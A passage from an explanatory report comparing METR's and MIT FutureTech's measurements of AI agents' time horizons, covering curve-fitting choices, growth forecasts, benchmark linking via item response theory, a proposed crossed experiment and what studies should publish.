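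Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting the shared curve bend. METR had tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each model, which left few observations for estimating each bend. A single bending curve for all models outperformed the shared straight line on all 12 measures. It also moved the horizons of some models in the 2- to 15-minute range outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The improvement came mainly from GPT-4-era models. The curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the bend affects the history of progress more than the latest horizons.

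The better-fitting curve gives each model a horizon and also an ability score that isn't converted into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than that curve's horizons do. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

### Two explanations for the fall

A logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. If tasks are chains of critical steps, as Mertens and colleagues suggest, the curve's slope is −γ/σ. Here γ is how fast the number of steps grows with the time a task takes a human, and σ is the variation between attempts in how many steps a system completes before failing.

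The slope alone can't separate these two quantities, but it limits them. Suppose the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, so that γ is 1. METR's slope of about −2 then requires a σ of 0.5, and the middle half of attempts would span about a twelvefold range in the number of steps completed before an error. The MIT slope of −0.27 requires a σ of 3.7 and a range of more than a hundred-million-fold, which is not a believable variation in how long a model can work without error. If σ is instead 0.5 in both cases, an office task that takes ten times as long has only about 36% more critical steps. Either longer office tasks in the survey add few dependent steps, or most failures are unrelated to a chain of such steps.

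In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simpler mechanism for METR's results. He assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do it twice, since an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has only a 25% chance of completing both.

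The constant-hazard model makes more specific predictions than a logistic curve because it has only one adjustable number, the half-life. In this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. The table compares these predictions with two logistic curves.

| Human time as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope −2 | Logistic, slope −0.27 |
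|---|---|---|---|
| 1/70 | 99% | 98% | 62% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 88% | 57% |
| 1/3 | 79% | 72% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 48% |
| 4 | 6% | 23% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12% | 43% |

Ord drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six agents and, without a formal comparison, judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others. A constant hazard rate predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, which gives a rough test. The ratio was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the prediction, but about a tenth for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Failures on easy tasks account for some of that difference, but even with a shared slope the ratio for Opus 4.6 is about a fifth.

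The MIT survey results don't fit a single constant hazard. The success rate is 63% on one-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it would fall to 1% on ten-hour tasks, but the survey's curve gives 57%.

Ord points out that a mixture of hazards could still produce a flat curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 100 hours and the other half have a half-life of 6 minutes. Average success is then 50% on one-hour tasks and 47% on ten-hour tasks, although every task follows the constant-hazard rule. An agent nearly always completes the easy tasks and fails the hard ones at both lengths. Success among METR's human testers fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. Ord suggests that the testers may be better than AI agents at repairing mistakes, or that their curve may reflect a similar mixture, of people with different ability.

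Repeated attempts help to separate bad luck from hard tasks. If fatal errors occurred at random and all tasks of the same length were equally risky, a model near its horizon would pass some attempts at a task and fail others. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that independent attempts on METR's fitted curves would give the same result every time for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual figure was 83%. Much of the uncertainty about whether a model will succeed at a given task length therefore comes from differences between tasks, as with GPT-5's all-or-nothing results.

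An average success rate of 50% doesn't show whether running an agent several times and keeping the best result will help. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance, eight attempts will produce at least one success 99.6% of the time. If the agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, eight attempts will solve no more tasks than one.

### Whether horizons are growing exponentially

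METR must also choose which curve to fit to the horizons of successive models. It fits a straight line to their logarithms, which assumes exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that METR's data support a slowdown just as well. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid, but placed its inflection point far in the future.

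The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They fitted the sigmoid to minimise errors in the horizons, whereas METR minimises errors in the horizons' logarithms. On the first measure, a 5-minute error counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon is 2 seconds, as for GPT-5, whose horizon is over 2 hours, so the latest models dominate the fit. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it.

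Later models have exceeded that sigmoid's ceiling. Its inflection point is around June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 2 hours on METR's original tasks. A sigmoid's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling, so the fitted ceiling should be about 4 hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. Even METR's lowest adjusted figure for Opus 4.6, which leaves out public tasks and corrects for noise, is above 5 hours.

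This rules out the plateau in their graph but not a later one. The early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so refitting the curve to longer horizons can move the inflection point later. The recent doubling times are harder to explain with a single sigmoid. Its percentage growth slows from the start, so its doubling time lengthens and is twice as long by the inflection point, whereas METR's estimated doubling times have become shorter in recent periods.

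Ge and colleagues' second model allows for a temporary acceleration. It treats an AI model's horizon as the product of its basic capability and a boost from reasoning, the training that teaches models to work through problems step by step. Each component follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for basic capability and June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, progress can look exponential while one technology takes over from another, but it levels off after the last one matures unless a new breakthrough arrives. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified version with any number of technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced.

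The two-part model is more plausible than the single sigmoid, since developers introduced reasoning training in late 2024 and progress sped up. But it is also harder to test, because its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026, by which time the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Ge and colleagues assume that the two components multiply, and they say this assumption needs more validation. They present their forecast as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also consider plausible.

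Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, published eight months later, does not challenge the exponential trend. They note that the method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it doesn't build the trend in. METR's horizons closely match the ability scores, so exponential growth in minutes corresponds to a fairly steady rise in ability, and a plateau would require that rise to slow.

Kwa and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. If a system had at least a 50% chance of completing every task that human experts can, however long, its 50% horizon would be infinite. But a system with narrower abilities can also have an enormous horizon on a particular task set. In the MIT survey, models succeed on 65% of healthcare practitioners' tasks, and the success rate hardly changes with task length. Extending that curve until it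 reaches 50% gives a horizon of millions of years.

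## How to reconcile curves that diverge

Differences in tasks, marking, human times and statistical choices could each explain part of the gap between METR's steep curve and MIT FutureTech's flat one. Researchers could separate these causes in seven steps. The first six mostly reuse data the two groups already have, and the seventh is a new experiment.

### State the target

Two curves conflict only if they measure the same thing, so a comparison has to specify the work, the standard of success and the conditions in which the AI runs. For example, a software company might ask how often a leading model, with tools but no human help, writes code that a colleague would accept unedited, on jobs that take a capable newcomer between 5 minutes and 30 hours.

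Neither METR nor the MIT survey measured exactly how well AI models with tools do work that a colleague would accept. METR's automated tests don't show whether code meets that standard, and the models in the MIT survey had no tools. Stating the target shows which adjustments each result needs, but not how large they should be. Sometimes it also shows that two results don't conflict. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizons on Claude.ai and on METR's tasks are compatible because only the Claude.ai figure includes human help.

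### Put the results on one scale

A time horizon depends on a model's overall success level and on the slope, which is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A doubling time depends on the slope and on how quickly models improve. A comparison should therefore start with the slope and the yearly gain in log-odds of success, each with a 95% interval, and add success rates at a few fixed task lengths.

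The table does this for leading models. The METR column assumes a slope of −2 and uses METR's 89-day doubling time for models released since 2024, roughly the same period the MIT survey covers. The success rates are for August 2025, for which the METR column uses GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes.

| | MIT FutureTech | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.31 (−0.35 to −0.27) | about −2 |
| Yearly gain in log-odds | 0.41 (0.37 to 0.45) | about 2.5 |
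| Doubling time | 2.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Success on 5-minute tasks | 78% | 96% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 72% | 75% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 66% | 33% |

The curves cross at about 73 minutes, so they almost agree at one hour, but at 8 hours they are 33 percentage points apart. The doubling times nearly match because the METR column excludes the slower growth before 2024.

Both the slope and the yearly gain are about six times as large on METR's tasks. In the chain-of-steps model that Mertens and colleagues propose, the slope is −γ/σ and the yearly gain is ρ/σ, where ρ is the yearly rise in the logarithm of the number of critical steps a model completes before a fatal error. If long office tasks simply added fewer dependent steps, γ would be smaller and the slope flatter, but the yearly gain would stay the same. A larger σ for the office tasks would fit the pattern better, because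 it would shrink both by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. It could come from anything that makes success depend less on task length and on the model, such as marking errors or large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

The evidence for a larger σ is only suggestive. Slower progress on office work, combined with shorter chains of steps, would produce the same numbers. METR's gain of 2.5 also depends on the recent acceleration, and its long-run trend gives only 1.06, or 2.6 times MIT's. The survey gives mixed evidence about marking errors. Across all 41 models, raters who failed one attention check recorded a yearly gain of 0.34, compared with 0.41 for those who passed all four. But random marking errors should also have flattened the slope, and the two groups' slopes were almost identical.

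### Exchange data and methods

Each group can fit its specification to the other's data. Mertens and colleagues have done part of this, and their results suggest that pooling the models doesn't cause the gap.

Applying each study's methods to the other's data would add more. Fitting the MIT equation with release dates to METR's leading models would give a direct estimate of the yearly gain, replacing the figure of 2.5, which relies on an assumed slope. To estimate uncertainty, METR resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, whereas Mertens and colleagues allow only for similarities between ratings by the same person. Resampling the MIT data by occupation and then by task would show whether the interval of −0.35 to −0.27 is too narrow to describe office work in general.

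This step can't separate the effects of tasks, marking and human times, because each dataset combines all three.

### Reweight both sets to a common mix

Researchers can label every task by kind, without looking at the results, and weight the tasks so that each kind has the same share at every length:

weight = target share ÷ share in the task set

Suppose the target mix is half drafting and half bug hunting. In the invented set, drafting makes up 90% of the 5-minute tasks and 10% of the 8-hour ones. To match the target, each short drafting task counts 0.56 times and each short bug hunt counts five times, with the weights reversed for the long tasks. Success is then 55% at both lengths, and the slope changes from −1.3 to zero.

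Large weights make the result less precise. If ten of the 100 short tasks in a set are bug hunts, and those ten are weighted to count for half of the success rate, the weighted sample is only about as informative as 36 equally weighted tasks.

Reweighting can't make up for a kind of task that one set lacks, because there are no results to weight. The MIT survey has no tasks in which a model must run a program and fix what goes wrong, and METR's technical tasks can't represent social work or food service. Researchers can compare only the kinds of task that both sets contain, perhaps written software and data problems. The survey has about 1,150 instances from computer and mathematical occupations that could supply such problems. Even then, reweighting assumes that tasks with the same label are equally hard.

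### Link the sets through shared models

Item response theory can connect task sets that have no tasks in common. It describes each attempt with this equation:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Discrimination is how strongly success on a task responds to ability. METR sets each task's difficulty in advance from the time humans take, whereas the general method estimates ability, difficulty and discrimination from the passes and failures. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses it to check whether candidates and questions in its aviation language test fit on one scale.

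Examiners use test equating to compare candidates who took different exam papers. They measure how much harder one paper was by looking at people who took both, or at questions that appeared in both. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of task set A and 80% of task set B, so B is easier by 1.39 in log-odds. A second model that scores 50% on B should then score about 20% on A.

That prediction assumes that A and B separate stronger from weaker models equally well, and checking this takes at least two models tested on both. If two models score 50% and 80% on A but 50% and 60% on B, then B is only about 0.3 times as sensitive to the same difference in ability.

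METR and MIT FutureTech both tested at least six of the same models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Researchers could plot these models' log-odds of success on MIT's tasks against their log-odds on METR's tasks of similar length. A shallow straight line would suggest that scores in the MIT survey rise less with ability than METR's do. If the models ranked differently on the two sets, the sets would probably be measuring different abilities. The comparison is imperfect because the models had tools only in METR's tests.

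*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same equation to average scores on whole benchmarks. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since a model links benchmarks only if it has scores on several. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

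Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Its scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues' ability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, even though METR's tasks are not among their 38 benchmarks. Ability rose by 0.55 units a year, which they convert to a doubling time of four to five months.

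Researchers could put the MIT survey on the same scale by entering each range of task lengths as a separate benchmark. This would show how much more ability an 8-hour office task demands than a 1-hour one, and they could compare that difference with the one for METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues warn that splitting a benchmark gives it extra weight, so the ranges should share the weight of one benchmark. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models have succeeded. It could do the same for METR's longest tasks.

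### Whether one ability score is enough

A single score can hide the differences between domains that this comparison is meant to find. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models do better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores predict. The problem is clearer when the comparison includes people. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of these tasks by difficulty fits both groups.

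Ho and colleagues accept that ability has more than one dimension. They defend the single score as a simple starting point that predicts well. On average, it explains 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between model rankings is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

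The high correlations support using the index to rank models, but they give weaker support for using it to compare progress between kinds of work. They are high partly because new models beat old ones at almost everything. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method also makes every domain's scores rise at the same overall pace, so the scores can't show whether software skills have improved faster than others.

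Estimating several abilities requires much more data. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimates 35 mathematical abilities, but it uses results on individual questions rather than average scores. The four-axis index had only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs gave different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones.

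Two ability scores per model, one for technical work and one for office work, might be enough to compare METR's tasks with MIT's. If the two scores were closely correlated across the models that both studies tested, a single scale would be reasonable.

### Run every reasonable specification

In specification-curve analysis, researchers list the reasonable options for each decision before seeing the results. They fit every sensible combination and plot the estimates in order of size, marking the choices behind each one. For this comparison, they could use three curve shapes, three ways of pooling models, three sets of task weights, three treatments of human times and two standards of success, and either include or exclude the shortest tasks. That gives 324 specifications for each dataset.

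The two groups have mostly varied one choice at a time, which can miss the effect of combining choices. Correcting the MIT slope only for the marking errors in the earlier example gives about −0.57, and correcting it only for errors in human times as large as those in METR's estimates gives about −0.51. Making both corrections gives about −1.1, close to the pooled slope of −1.08 for METR's data.

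The match shows that errors too small to explain the gap separately could explain much of it together. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the marking error rates are assumptions and METR's slope is about −1.9 when each model has its own level of success.

The 324 estimates all come from the same data, so they would not be independent evidence. Even if most of them agreed, a flaw in the tasks or the marking could affect them all.

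### Run a crossed experiment

A crossed experiment would test the same models on both task sets and score every result both ways.

The experiment would use the 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in METR's revised set, except any that take less than 5 minutes. It would add 320 O*NET instances, with 80 in each of four ranges: 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, 2 to 8 hours and 8 to 40 hours. Half of these instances would come from computer and mathematical occupations. Judging by the precision of the MIT survey, 320 instances would give an estimate of the slope with a standard error of about 0.1, small enough to distinguish a slope of −0.3 from one of −0.6.

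Six models released over at least two years, including some that both groups have already tested, would attempt every task. They would do METR's tasks as agents with tools. They would do each O*NET instance twice, once by writing a single answer of up to 700 words and once as agents that must deliver the finished work.

METR's tasks already have scoring programs. For each O*NET instance, a specialist would write a checklist before seeing any answers, and a result would pass only if it met every requirement. Two experienced workers would also rate one result per model, task and condition on the MIT scale from 1 to 9, without seeing each other's ratings. Software engineers would rate the METR results and could run the code. The total would be fewer than 10,000 ratings, about a sixth of the number in the MIT survey.

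**Human time.** The researchers would choose ten O*NET instances from each range of lengths. For each one, they would pay three workers to do the whole job and three others to write only the 700-word answer. If the ranges averaged 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, the whole jobs would take about 640 hours and cost about $48,000 at $75 an hour. They would record both failed and successful attempts. Forty timed instances would show how large the errors in the reported times are and whether they grow with length, though they couldn't replace all the reported times.

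The researchers would then fit one equation to all the results, letting the slope and yearly gain vary with the task set and the scoring method. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| If the gap comes from | Slope on O*NET tasks | Slope on METR's tasks | Yearly gain on O*NET tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| the kind of task | stays flat with checklists | stays steep with worker ratings | little change |
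| the standard of success | steeper with checklists | flatter with worker ratings | may change with the scoring |
| random marking errors | steeper after correction for disagreement between raters | flatter with worker ratings | rises in proportion to the slope |
| errors in reported times | steeper after correction with timed results | no change | no change |
| short answers to long jobs | steeper when models must do the whole job | no change | may change |

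Several explanations could be partly right, and the size of each change would show how much it contributes. If long jobs took much longer than short ones but their 700-word answers did not take much longer to produce, the reported times would overstate how much work the models had to do in the survey.

The experiment would leave open the large question of how often the same model would succeed in a workplace where it had to find the necessary information itself.

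### When to keep the curves separate

Researchers shouldn't merge curves that measure different things. They should keep results for unaided models separate from results for models working with people. They should also keep two studies' curves separate if the models tested in both rank differently on the two task sets, if the task sets have no kinds of task in common, or if human time is the time to finish a whole job in one study and the time to write a short answer in the other.

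An average of two such curves may describe neither kind of work. In August 2025, the success rates on 8-hour tasks were 33% for METR's technical tasks and 66% for MIT's written ones. Their average, about 50%, is too high for the technical tasks and too low for the written ones. An employer could weight the two rates by its own mix of work. If 30% of its 8-hour tasks resembled METR's and 70% resembled MIT's, the expected success rate would be about 56%, assuming its conditions and standards matched those of the studies.

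### What studies should publish

Other researchers can make these comparisons only if a study publishes enough detail:

- the result of every attempt, with the exact model version, the harness and any limits on time or spending;
- each task's kind and family, its human time, how the researchers obtained that time, and how many people tried and failed;
- the slope, the yearly gain and the success rates at several fixed lengths, with standard errors;
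- the covariance between the slope and the yearly gain, which others need to calculate an interval for the doubling time;
- a second, independent score for a random sample of results;
- the number of tasks that the researchers screened out, their reasons, and model results on a sample of those tasks;
- every specification they tried, with the code.

Publishing the tasks risks letting developers train models on them. A group can still release the results and task labels without the instructions or solutions. It can also set aside a few dozen tasks for other groups to run privately, which would give future studies shared tasks as well as shared models.
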